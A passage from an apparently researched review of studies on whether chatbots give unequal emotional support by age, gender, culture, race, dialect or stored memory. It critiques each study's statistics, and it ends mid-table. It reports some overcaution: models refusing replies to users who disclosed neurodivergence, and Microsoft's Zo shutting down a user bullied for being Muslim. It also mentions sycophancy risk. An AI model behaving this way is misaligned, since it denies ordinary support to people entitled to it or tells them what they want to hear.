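| Model | Emotional reaction, alone | Emotional reaction, combined | Exploration, alone | Exploration, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | −0.230 | −0.114 | −0.606 | −0.512 |
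| GPT-4o mini | −0.100 | −0.038 | −0.840 | −0.434 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.556 | −0.458 | −0.713 | −0.463 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.350 | −0.361 | −0.226 | −0.421 |

Interpretation hardly changed. Averaged over all three parts of EPITOME, the label alone lowered the score by between 0.19 points (Gemini) and 0.43 points (DeepSeek). By comparison, the largest racial gap in the audit by Gabriel and colleagues was about 0.075.

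With a single age or culture label, every change in exploration adds up to an even number of points over the 300 replies, which suggests that the classifier always scored exploration as 0 or 2, never 1. If so, GPT-4o mini's drop of 0.840 means that 126 fewer of its 300 replies asked about the person's experience, compared with 91 fewer for Llama, 107 for DeepSeek and 34 for Gemini.

The wording of the replies suggests that language tied to the persona's identity took the place of the questions. Llama was especially likely to use "filial" and "piety" with Confucian personas, "modesty" with African-Islamic ones, and "mate" and "dude" with men. Suppose someone writes that her father read her diary. A reply to the blank persona might end, "Have you been able to tell him how that felt?" A reply to the Confucian persona might instead include a remark that respect for one's parents can make anger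 hard to express. That remark could be perceptive, or a stereotype that doesn't apply to her. Malik and colleagues conclude that replies to Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American personas overemphasised culture at the expense of emotional depth.

Remarks about culture may have raised some EPITOME scores. The African-Islamic label raised Gemini's interpretation score by 0.253 but lowered its emotional reaction and exploration scores by 0.200 each.

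Exploration also dropped with the Western label "Protestant Europe", by 0.320 in Llama, 0.440 in GPT-4o mini and 0.506 in DeepSeek. The label "English-speaking" changed it by no more than 0.160 in any model. One explanation is that these models already wrote as if to an English-speaking user, so that label added little, while any other culture gave them something to comment on.

### Combining age, gender and culture

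Real people have an age, a gender and a culture all at once, so Malik and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a label to the rest of a persona:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a, B) − Y(s, B)]

B stands for the persona's other labels. To measure the effect of "55+", for example, the calculation compares each persona that has this label with the same persona without it, then averages over the 300 accounts and the 45 combinations of culture and gender.

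Most effects of age and gender shrank or reversed. Each cell below gives the change in exploration when the label appeared alone, then the change when it appeared in a combination.

| Model | Age 0–17 | Age 55+ | Gender-queer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.053, 0.096 | −0.206, 0.015 | 0.008, 0.091 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.220, 0.023 | −0.200, −0.027 | −0.300, −0.018 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.273, 0.055 | −0.180, 0.015 | −0.193, 0.045 |
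| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.340, 0.077 | 0.326, 0.031 | 0.173, −0.016 |

The paper's summary and detailed results differ on how much the effect of "55+" on exploration changed in Llama. The summary gives a change from −0.667 to −0.003, while the detailed results give −0.206 to 0.015. The detailed figures are more believable, because the same summary puts all of Llama's single-label age effects between −0.206 and 0.176. In both versions, the penalty for older users nearly vanished. The combined results for Llama may contain another error, because the gender-queer and non-binary labels have identical effects on all three parts of EPITOME.

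Malik and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to interactions between attributes, but a change in the baseline is a simpler explanation. A label tested alone is compared with a persona that has no labels, so the result includes the effect of describing the user at all. This is clearest for Gemini, whose exploration score rose by between 0.206 and 0.340 with every age label and by between 0.173 and 0.240 with every gender label. It is more likely that Gemini asked more questions whenever it had some description of the user than that each age and gender had its own positive effect. In the combined comparison, 44 of the 45 baselines already include at least one label, so most of this general effect cancels out.

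Without labels, the models put together a description from the account, such as "a nursing student accused of reporting someone for cheating". An irrelevant label, such as "I am left-handed", would have been a better baseline than no label. If it changed the replies as much as "I am 55 or over" did, the change would have little to do with age.

The combined figure is also an average, so it can hide how a label's effect varies from person to person. A label that lowered scores for women and raised them equally for men would have an average effect of zero. The average for "55+" therefore doesn't show how the models treated older Confucian women, for example.

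The Confucian penalty is more robust than the others. In the combined comparison, exploration still fell by 0.42 to 0.51 in all four models, and the penalty in Gemini was larger than before. Comparing two culture labels directly avoids the problem of the blank baseline. In the combined results, Confucian personas scored 0.42 to 0.69 lower on exploration than English-speaking ones, and the gap in emotional reaction was 0.03 in GPT-4o mini, 0.22 in Llama, 0.42 in Gemini and 0.44 in DeepSeek.

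Malik and colleagues report that replies to Confucian, under-18 and gender-queer personas often diverged from replies to more dominant groups. Only the Confucian personas consistently got both less warmth and fewer questions. Replies to young people were warmer, with the label "0–17" raising emotional reaction in every model, by 0.040 to 0.266 alone and by 0.046 to 0.203 in combination with other labels. The gender-queer label alone also raised it slightly in every model, by 0.022 to 0.080.

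### Naming the emotion

In the separate emotion-recognition task, the models named the emotion in each account with a single word. Their overall accuracy was between about 12% and 18%. These figures probably understate how well the models did, because they could answer with any word and Malik and colleagues checked for a match with the original label. An answer of "upset" would presumably count as wrong if the label was "anger".

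To compare answers more finely, they used a lexicon that rates words from 0 to 1 on eight basic emotions, including anger, fear and joy, and calculated how each persona changed the average rating. According to the paper's text, emotion intensity for Confucian personas was about 0.40 below the baseline across the four models. But the paper's table shows drops in anger of only 0.035, 0.036 and 0.047 in three models and 0.006 in Gemini, and no other emotion drops by close to 0.40. The figure in the text probably has a misplaced decimal point, since most ratings in the lexicon are below 0.2 and an average drop of 0.40 would hardly be possible.

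Three of the four models were slightly more accurate with the Confucian label than with the English-speaking one, so a lower anger rating doesn't mean that the model understood the person less well. Three models chose angrier words for gender-queer personas than for the blank persona, by 0.015 to 0.032, while Llama showed almost no difference.

The reversals the paper highlights in this task are even smaller. In Llama, the label "male" changed the anger rating by −0.005 on its own and by +0.003 in combination, while "female" changed it by +0.007 on its own and by −0.006 in combination. With 300 accounts and such low accuracy, these changes are too small to support any conclusion about gender.

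### Are replies to women warmer?

The reply scores are more suggestive. In all four models, replies to female personas scored 0.016 to 0.110 higher on emotional reaction than replies to male personas, whether gender was the only label or one of several. If the effect of changing the label varied between accounts with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 300 accounts would be uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so most of these gaps could individually be due to chance. The consistent direction makes a small preference for women plausible, though the four results aren't fully independent because all the models replied to the same accounts.

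Another study seems to offer stronger evidence, but accounts of its findings conflict. In March 2025, UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds* reported that GPT-4o empathised more when told that the person it was responding to was female. The study, *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2024), began with 756 videos in which 126 undergraduates described the three best and three worst events of their lives. Then 2,586 crowdworkers read transcripts and scored from 1 to 5 how much empathy they felt for the storyteller, with about three people rating each story. The researchers then asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the same questions.

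GPT-4o gave itself higher ratings than people did. Cohen's d expresses each difference in standard deviations.

| Rating (1–5) | People | GPT-4o | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall empathy | 3.23 | 3.62 | 0.34 |
| Feelings, such as sympathy | 3.05 | 3.89 | 0.81 |
| Taking the storyteller's perspective | 3.09 | 4.00 | 1.29 |

GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.25). On taking the storyteller's perspective, there was almost no correlation (0.02).

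The press release and the paper differ on whose gender GPT-4o was told. According to the press release, it was the storyteller's. According to the paper's methods, the researchers gave GPT-4o the gender of the crowdworker who had rated the story and asked it to answer as that reader. In the first version of the paper, adding the reader's gender raised GPT-4o's average overall rating by 0.076 points, pooled across male and female readers. Telling GPT-4o how similar the reader's own experience had been raised the rating slightly more, by 0.094 points.

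UC Santa Cruz reports a difference between women and men but doesn't give its size, so the claim shouldn't carry much weight. If the claim is right, it is about how GPT-4o rated its own empathy for a story, and none of the students received a reply. Roshanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their study risks conflating the measurement of empathy with its expression, since a model could rate its empathy at 5 and still write a curt reply.

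*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion-style conversations, gives another hint that models treat women differently. It found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more than with men's, a difference of 0.19. This resembles the endorsing behaviour that Chi and colleagues measured. But the result comes from real conversations, so the women may have said things that were easier to agree with, and the paper treats it as exploratory because some subgroups are small.

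### Sixty-five identities, and a case where equal warmth is the complaint

Changing one detail about the writer can expose a failure that is clear without statistics. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a failure in Zo, a Microsoft chatbot. When a user wrote that they sometimes got bullied, Zo expressed sympathy and asked what had happened. When the user wrote that they sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had "no interest in chatting about religion". Microsoft had designed Zo to avoid controversial subjects, and words such as "Muslim" and "Jew" shut the conversation down. The company withdrew Zo in the United States in 2019.

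Cuadra and colleagues looked for comparable problems in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 65 identities. The identities covered 12 categories, including race, religion, housing status, body size and neurodiversity, plus a thirteenth for harmful ideologies such as Nazism. The researchers inserted each identity into three prompts:

- The first asks whether a person with this identity would be offended if the user called them sensitive.
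- In the second, a user with this identity is ill, worries that other people will treat them differently because of who they are, and wants advice.
- In the third, the user insults the chatbot, admits to low self-esteem and asks for a compliment.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered every prompt twice, once as written and once after an instruction to be empathetic, giving 390 replies per model. At least two researchers coded all of GPT-3.5's replies by hand, then used those codes to look for telling examples among GPT-4's replies.

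The models sometimes refused to answer when the user disclosed a neurodivergent identity. They also showed as much empathy to a homophobic user as to a gay one, and some replies were encouraging about Nazism or xenophobia. In an exploratory test, a user who claimed to be a Nazi wrote about feeling there was "no point to it all". When instructed to be empathetic, the model replied without condemning the ideology.

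Here Cuadra and colleagues object that the models treated people too similarly, which is the opposite of a failure of demographic parity, and they call such empathy flippant. That criticism seems right where the model praised the ideology, but less clearly so for the despairing Nazi, who may need help like anyone else. A supportive reply can take someone's despair seriously without approving of their politics.

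The study identifies kinds of failure more reliably than it shows how common they are. It has only one reply per combination, so a refusal might be due to chance rather than the identity. The prompt about illness also asks directly how the user's identity might affect their care, so a good answer should differ between, for example, a homeless person and a wealthy one.

### Two null results from health care

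Some experiments that changed a patient's race found no difference. Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, used records of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama-3-70B to write discharge instructions for each patient four times, changing only the recorded race or ethnicity (African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White).

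They compared how positive, subjective and easy to read the language was, and which words were most common. The only significant difference was in how many names of people, places, organisations and so on GPT-4 included (p = 0.047), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

This doesn't contradict the large effects that Malik and colleagues found, even though both studies tested Llama-3-70B. Discharge instructions leave little room for warmth, and a program that scores positive language doesn't measure whether a text shows understanding. The requests also differed in how they presented identity. The HIV study listed race as one entry in a table of patient details, whereas the persona requests included an instruction to base the reply on the persona.

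The HIV study could also have missed a small difference. Each patient appeared in all four versions, so the most sensitive analysis would compare each patient's four texts. Hanna and colleagues instead used tests that treat the four groups as unrelated, so ordinary variation between patients can obscure any effect of race. They acknowledge that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences.

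Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, addressed several of these problems. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. Each patient had one of four races and one of two sexes. The prompt stated the patient's race and sex in one condition and gave only a name in another. They compared each patient with a White man with the same case.

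None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the two studies remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Differences in the models' ratings of pain severity were all equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids is weaker because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The few differences that remained significant after a less demanding correction, within a single model, favoured Black patients.

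The models answered in a fixed data format and weren't replying to anyone who needed comfort, so this result can't be carried over to supportive replies, but the method can. Young and Matthews reran the same prompts to measure how often each model changed its answer, a rate they call the noise floor. Suppose a chatbot switches from a warm reply to a cool one in 10% of cases when the prompt stays the same. If it also switches in 10% of cases when the writer's race is changed from White to Black, the experiment has found no effect of race. Studies that never repeat a prompt can't make this comparison.

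### Names, dialects and languages

People who write to a chatbot for support rarely state their race. But their name may suggest it if they sign a message or the assistant has stored the name from an earlier conversation.

Such a cue can have a different effect from a label. Young and Matthews describe work by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The measured bias could vary in size and direction depending on the cue. A null result for "I am Black" therefore doesn't guarantee a null result for a name. A study that uses one name per group also can't separate the effect of race from the associations of that name, which is why the pain study used two names per group.

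Dialect is harder to leave out of a message than a name, because every message is written in some dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions in several English dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects, and typos widened the gap. If support chatbots behave the same way, the effect of typos would matter, since someone typing on a phone while upset is likely to make some.

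An earlier study that Harvey and colleagues describe is closer to emotional support. Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including African American, Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, and asked native speakers of each variety to evaluate the replies. Replies to minoritized dialects contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. Both models are old, and the messages were existing texts rather than requests for help. But a condescending reply could harm someone in distress even if it scored well for warmth.

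A good dialect test has to keep meaning and tone fixed, which is difficult. A widely used collection pairs tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers wrote in standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that the crowdworkers also made the tweets more formal and often removed swear words, against their instructions. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than its standard version. A model that responded more coldly to the originals might be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

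For support messages, changing only the grammar would be safer. "He don't never call me back" and "He never calls me back" describe the same hurt at about the same length. But they still differ in formality, so the experiment would also need informal messages in standard English for comparison.

Language raises the same problem on a larger scale, because translation changes every word and a good reply in one country may be wrong in another. A US crisis line, for example, is no use to someone in Mexico. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a test that takes this into account. One language model plays a person seeking help over several messages, and another scores the chatbot's side of the conversation from 1 to 10 on 19 measures, including whether it recognised a crisis and offered suitable local help. The test exists in Mexican Spanish and US English, but the published studies used only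 the Spanish version, so they can't show whether Spanish speakers get worse support than English speakers.

They do show how much noise such a comparison would have to overcome. When Chacón Sartori ran the same scenarios five times with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. Some of that variation comes from the model playing the help-seeker, whose improvised story differs each time. A single conversation in each language could therefore make either language look far safer than the other.

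## Assistants that remember who the user is

An assistant with memory may already have stored a help-seeker's name, job or religion when they write to it. Researchers can therefore keep the message the same and change only the stored details. The message can describe a bad day without stating the writer's age group or culture, and the set-up resembles products that people already use.

The software around a language model normally handles user memory, without changing the model itself. It saves facts from one conversation and adds them to the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's message, in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry memories between conversations, according to *PersistBench* (2026). In the accounts summarised by *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), consumer products keep a lasting store of facts about the user and a short list of dated summaries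 of recent chats, and the model has tools to add or delete memories. The summaries go into the prompt whether or not they are relevant to the new message, so a summary of a chat about fasting for Ramadan could still be there when the same person writes about an exam.

Suppose two people write, "I failed my nursing exam again and I can't face telling my mum." The assistant's memory adds to the prompt that one is a single mother who works nights and the other is a man who lives with his parents and has no job. A thoughtful friend would use this knowledge, perhaps by asking the mother when she last had time to revise, so the replies can differ without being unfair. A difference is harder to defend when the stored facts are irrelevant to the question.

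### Advantaged and disadvantaged profiles

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for that kind of distortion. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores come from systems well behind the current ones.

Fang and colleagues' main test was the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, which has 42 multiple-choice questions about people in short scenarios. In a sample question they give, Kevin unexpectedly learns he will get a promotion, and the model must choose what he most likely feels from pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt. The correct answer is joy. Kevin is a stranger to the user, so the answer shouldn't depend on who the user is.

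To create the stored facts, the researchers took 30 base profiles from an existing collection and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. The versions differ in demographics, family background, social connections and personal assets. One advantaged historian is a white man with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and a Georgian townhouse with a private library. His disadvantaged counterpart is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges, rents a mouldy basement and sells plasma to pay for interlibrary loans. Crowdworkers judged the profiles realistic, but they are far more dramatic than a typical stored memory. The two versions also differ in race, sex, income and family at once, so a gap in results between them can't be traced to any one of these factors.

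Fang and colleagues then tried to remove questions whose answers might depend on a person's background. Annotators who had answered a question correctly saw two profiles, one advantaged and one disadvantaged, and judged whether two such people would give the same answer. The researchers dropped the nine questions for which at least 20% of the judgments were "no", leaving 33.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models. The gap is the advantaged score minus the disadvantaged one.

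| Model | No memory | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91 | 80.10 | 77.37 | +2.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85 | 81.62 | 76.57 | +5.05 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85 | 64.91 | 62.24 | +2.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.55 | 75.96 | 70.81 | +5.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.73 | 74.81 | 75.58 | −0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.05 | 67.47 | 67.89 | −0.42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64 | 69.92 | 69.49 | +0.43 |
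| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64 | 58.69 | 65.56 | −6.87 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 30 of the 33 questions correctly without memory. It averaged 26.4 with an advantaged profile and 25.5 with a disadvantaged one. Having any profile lowered its score by about four questions, while the type of profile changed it by about one. Llama 3.2 90B shows the same pattern more strongly, losing about 20 percentage points with an advantaged profile and a further 2.7 with a disadvantaged one.

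For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the type of profile mattered more than whether there was one. An advantaged profile lowered their scores by about 3 points each, and a disadvantaged profile lowered them by another 5. Six of the 15 models, all of them large, scored significantly worse with disadvantaged profiles.

Small models didn't follow this pattern. Qwen2.5 7B scored 6.9 points higher with disadvantaged profiles, the largest gap of all, and Qwen3 4B showed no significant gap. Ten models did significantly worse with both types of profile than with none, while GPT-OSS 20B did better with both. Some of the significant drops were tiny, such as half a point for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

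### How firm are these gaps?

A difference of one question in 33 could come from two or three questions on which a model's answer is close to a toss-up. The difference may be real for those questions but not appear with a different set.

A second set of scores in the appendix offers a partial check. These scores appear to come from all 42 questions, since each no-memory score equals a whole number of correct answers out of 42. Five of the six large models, all except Llama 3.1 405B, still did significantly worse with disadvantaged profiles. The reversed gap in Qwen2.5 7B shrank from 6.9 points to 0.6, while one in Qwen3 4B grew from 0.8 to 4.2. The small models' results therefore depend heavily on the nine questions found only in the full set, or on errors in the data. For example, Ministral 8B supposedly got 24 of the 33 questions right but only 21 of the full 42, which is impossible if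 both scores come from the same answers. The main results also seem to mix the two versions of the test, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's no-memory score of 69.05 corresponds to 29 out of 42 but to no whole number out of 33.

The gap shrank but did not disappear when Fang and colleagues repeated the test with a system that retrieved only the three profile sentences most relevant to each question. It was 4.0 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.8 when the whole profile was in the prompt, and 3.7 points in Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 6.7.

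The drop in accuracy from memory itself is harder to interpret, because any irrelevant text can make a model less accurate. When the researchers put unrelated conversations before each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%. Its losses with the profiles were under 2 points. As in the study by Malik and colleagues, a baseline of irrelevant facts, such as a favourite colour, would have shown how much of the loss was related to identity. Comparing advantaged with disadvantaged profiles is more informative, because both prompts contain a profile. Fang and colleagues found no significant link between profile length and accuracy in the models they checked.

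When DeepSeek-R1 answered incorrectly, its written reasoning had drawn on the stored profile in 71% of cases with disadvantaged users and 93% with advantaged ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, the one model that clearly improved with memory, the figures were only 4% and 2%. This suggests that models do better on such questions when they don't use the profile.

Income alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a smaller experiment, Fang and colleagues added an income, an education level or a disability to ten simpler profiles. None of these made a significant difference in Llama 4 Maverick, even when an income above $200,000 or below $15,000 was compared with one in between. Ten profiles may be too few to detect a small effect, but the result is also consistent with the gap in the main experiment coming from the many vivid details of hardship, which an assistant's memory of a real user would rarely contain.

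### Gender, religion and age

To separate the effects of age, gender, religion and race, Fang and colleagues built 81 profiles covering every combination of three options for each trait. They then estimated how much each trait changed accuracy, accounting for differences between questions.

The paper's methods and appendix describe the baseline user as a white Christian man aged about 35 to 64, but the caption of its main chart describes him as a white non-religious man aged 25 to 34. The figures below use the appendix's version and show, in percentage points, the effects on the emotional-understanding test with a p-value below 0.05. A dash means that the appendix lists no such effect.

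| Model | Muslim | Non-binary | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | – | +3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | −2.3 | −2.6 | – |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | – | −3.0 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | – | +1.8 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | – | – | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | – | +3.5 | −4.7 |

Two models did worse with Muslim profiles, while the effects for non-binary and older users went in both directions. Effects of race were weaker. The main text contradicts these figures in places, describing Qwen3 4B as much better with Muslim and non-binary users although the appendix shows the reverse. The confusion over the baseline can't explain this, because the standard version of Qwen3 4B scored lower with Muslim profiles than with Christian or non-religious profiles.

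The appendix also labels its error ranges as 95% intervals, but they are only about as wide as 80% intervals, so some effects look more certain than they are. For example, one interval excludes zero even though the p-value is 0.134.

For the advice test, Fang and colleagues adapted the 44 scenarios of the Situational Test of Emotion Management. In one of the originals, Shona hasn't spoken to her nephew for months, and when she calls, he can talk for only five minutes. The options include visiting him, continuing to call from time to time and accepting that there is nothing she can do. The researchers rewrote the scenarios in the first person, as a user asking what to do about their own problem, and scored the model's choice against an expert ranking of the four options.

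The largest effect was in the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score was 0.102 lower for women than for men and 0.041 lower for non-binary users. If each answer is scored right or wrong, as the statistical appendix describes, the first figure means about one fewer correct answer in every ten questions. Another part of the appendix describes a score from 1 to 4 for each question, which would make the same gap much less important. By contrast, the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.048 higher for non-binary users than for men, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.020 higher.

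Fang and colleagues report that models showed less bias when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This is true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the advice test, where reasoning cut the penalty for women from 0.102 to 0.036 and left no significant penalty for non-binary users. But on the same test, the standard version of Qwen3 4B had no significant gaps, while its reasoning version had a gap in favour of non-binary users.

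Eight traits, seven model versions and two tests made 112 comparisons, of which about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Twenty passed, so profiles probably affected some of these models. But the direction of the effect varied so much that, according to the appendix, no group was better or worse off across all models and tasks.

The ambiguous questions may not have been removed from the demographic tests. The appendix gives 3,402 questions for the demographic test of understanding (81 × 42) and 3,564 for the advice test (81 × 44). Either those counts predate the removal, or the demographic results include the nine questions that annotators had flagged in each test.

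In the screening, annotators also judged whether two people would agree about what Shona should do, but not whether both should get the same advice about their own nephews. Visiting in person may be the best plan for someone who lives nearby and has free weekends, but a poor one for someone with two jobs and no car. So some of the advice that counted as wrong may have been sensible for the user, although this explains a gap between men and women less convincingly.

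### A correct choice can still come with a cold reply

Both tests measure whether a model picks the right emotion or action from a list, not how much empathy it expresses. A model could correctly choose joy for Kevin and still answer a frightened user curtly, or wrongly choose relief and still be warm to everyone.

The understanding test is especially far from a support conversation because none of its questions are about the user's feelings. It shows that irrelevant facts about the user can affect a model's judgment of other people. A model with this weakness might also misread the user, which could make its reply worse, but the study tests neither step. Fang and colleagues also tried a training remedy on two small models. They conclude that personalised empathy may widen social inequalities, and their results are a good reason to test actual replies for this effect.

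### What happened when ChatGPT stored a different name

OpenAI has used real requests to ChatGPT to study a much simpler memory, the user's first name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, and that the most common single memory was "User's name is" followed by the name.

The researchers used 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had written between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They took only the first message of each chat and generated new replies to it, changing the stored name. The gender test used 30 common American names, such as Ashley and Anthony. The race tests used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White men and women. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and most of the detailed results came from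 GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o graded the replies. Its input included a request and two replies, but not the user name each reply was written for. It then classified whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. One request concerned projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

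h = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

In this example, h is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If women's names instead got education 60% of the time and men's names 40%, h would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20. The ECE example also shows that a finding from a single prompt can depend on the prompt's exact wording. ChatGPT's choice varied with the name when the user asked for "5" projects, but not when the user asked for "some".

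In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were mostly lower, but the judge was less reliable for race. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

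GPT-4o mini's rates of harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high when ChatGPT stored the user's name in its memory as when the name was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. One possible reason is that Custom Instructions came with a note that the profile was irrelevant to nearly all requests and an instruction to mention it only when it was directly related. Experimenters who paste a profile into a prompt may therefore see different results than a product's users would.

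Stating a user's gender directly had less effect than giving a name. Eloundou and colleagues compared the profile "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." with one that mentioned only Canada, and found lower rates of harmful stereotypes than when they compared women's and men's names. Models may be more careful when a user states their gender, but the difference could also be smaller because neither profile described a man.

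### Quality, tone and the missing support conversations

GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's replies on nine qualities, including accuracy, engagement, and tone and politeness. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), therefore describes the answers as equally good whatever the user's name.

A separate analysis did find slight differences in style. The judge compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better fitted a description, with a tie counting as half for each side. A result of 50% means no difference. These are some of the results for women's names:

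- simpler language, all chats: 52.1%
- positive and encouraging, all chats: 50.3%
- more personable, career advice: 52.1%
- more questions for the user, career advice: 50.8%
- more emotive expressions, restaurant recommendations: 52.5%

These differences are in the same direction as the slightly warmer replies to female personas that Malik and colleagues found, but they are very small. People often disagreed with the judge about style. On simpler language, for example, they chose the same reply as the judge only 58% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues treat this analysis as a demonstration of the method and expect that human ratings would be closer to 50%. They found no significant style differences between replies to Black and White names across all chats.

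Little of this concerns emotional support. The researchers sorted requests into 66 tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter and planning a trip, but none is emotional support. The six health-related tasks cover medication, symptoms, procedures and medical advice. Together, the tasks account for only about 30% of the prompts the researchers sorted. The random sample of all chats probably includes some people in distress, but an average over every kind of request could hide a sizeable gap between groups in the replies those people received. The study also covers only the first reply, while a support conversation may continue for many messages.

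OpenAI still uses a version of the names test, and has run it on models up to GPT-5.6. According to its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, the test uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name typical of men or women and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI divides the result by ten to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. The adjusted scores, where lower is better, were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. They show no steady improvement, and the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is within the margin of error. Neither these scores nor the 2024 rates measure warmth, and the two sets should not be compared directly because the prompts were different.

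In a separate project, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. OpenAI reports that the update cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The accompanying safety tests mainly measured whether a reply contained content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The overall reduction could have benefited every group equally, or some groups much more than others.

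### Choosing which memory to use

Researchers have also begun to test memory in support conversations themselves. In *ENPMR-Bench* (2026), the model gets a user's profile, including name, age and occupation, along with a bank of memories. At each turn it must choose a memory and use it in a supportive reply:

(reply, chosen memory) = LLM(H, P, M)

H is the conversation so far, P is the profile and M is the memory bank. The benchmark mainly tests whether the model recognises what the person needs and picks a memory that helps. But the formula also allows identity to lead to unequal support, because the profile could affect the wording of the reply or which memory the model chooses. Given the same message and memories, a model might remind a man of an exam he once passed and a woman of an argument with her mother. Both replies could be warm and specific, and score equally well on EPITOME, although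 only the first offers encouragement.

An assistant can also bring up a relevant memory at the wrong time. *Remembering Is Not Enough* tests this in mental-health support over several sessions. It treats talk of longer-term recovery as premature while a person is still in crisis, unless they raise it themselves. Its assistant stores the latest fact on each topic separately from older ones, because a user's circumstances change. An assistant that still treats someone as unemployed months after they found a job could misjudge their problems even if it has no bias against unemployed people.

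*PersistBench* warns that a user profile built up over many conversations could also make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Sycophancy resembles the endorsing behaviour that Chi and colleagues measured, and memory could increase it more for some groups than for others.

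## Ratings and outcomes from people who seek help

A score computed from the text of a reply can't show whether the reply helped anyone, so researchers have to ask the people who received it. Practical advice, which EPITOME doesn't score, may help a great deal, while a sentence with the top score for warmth may seem to the person seeking help like something the chatbot tells everyone. If groups differ in what they need or find believable, replies with equal scores could help one group more than another, and a group whose replies score lower might benefit just as much.

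### Warm replies that seem false

Lissak, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, sampled 80 posts from r/LGBTeens, a Reddit forum for queer teenagers. They collected four replies to each: the most upvoted comment on the forum, a reply from Google's Bard, and two from the free version of ChatGPT, one of which followed a list of instructions for good support. Three queer raters with university degrees then answered ten questions about the replies. The researchers didn't tell them who had written which. These are the average scores on four of the questions, where "no" counts as 0, "partially" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1:

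| Question | Reddit comment | Bard | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
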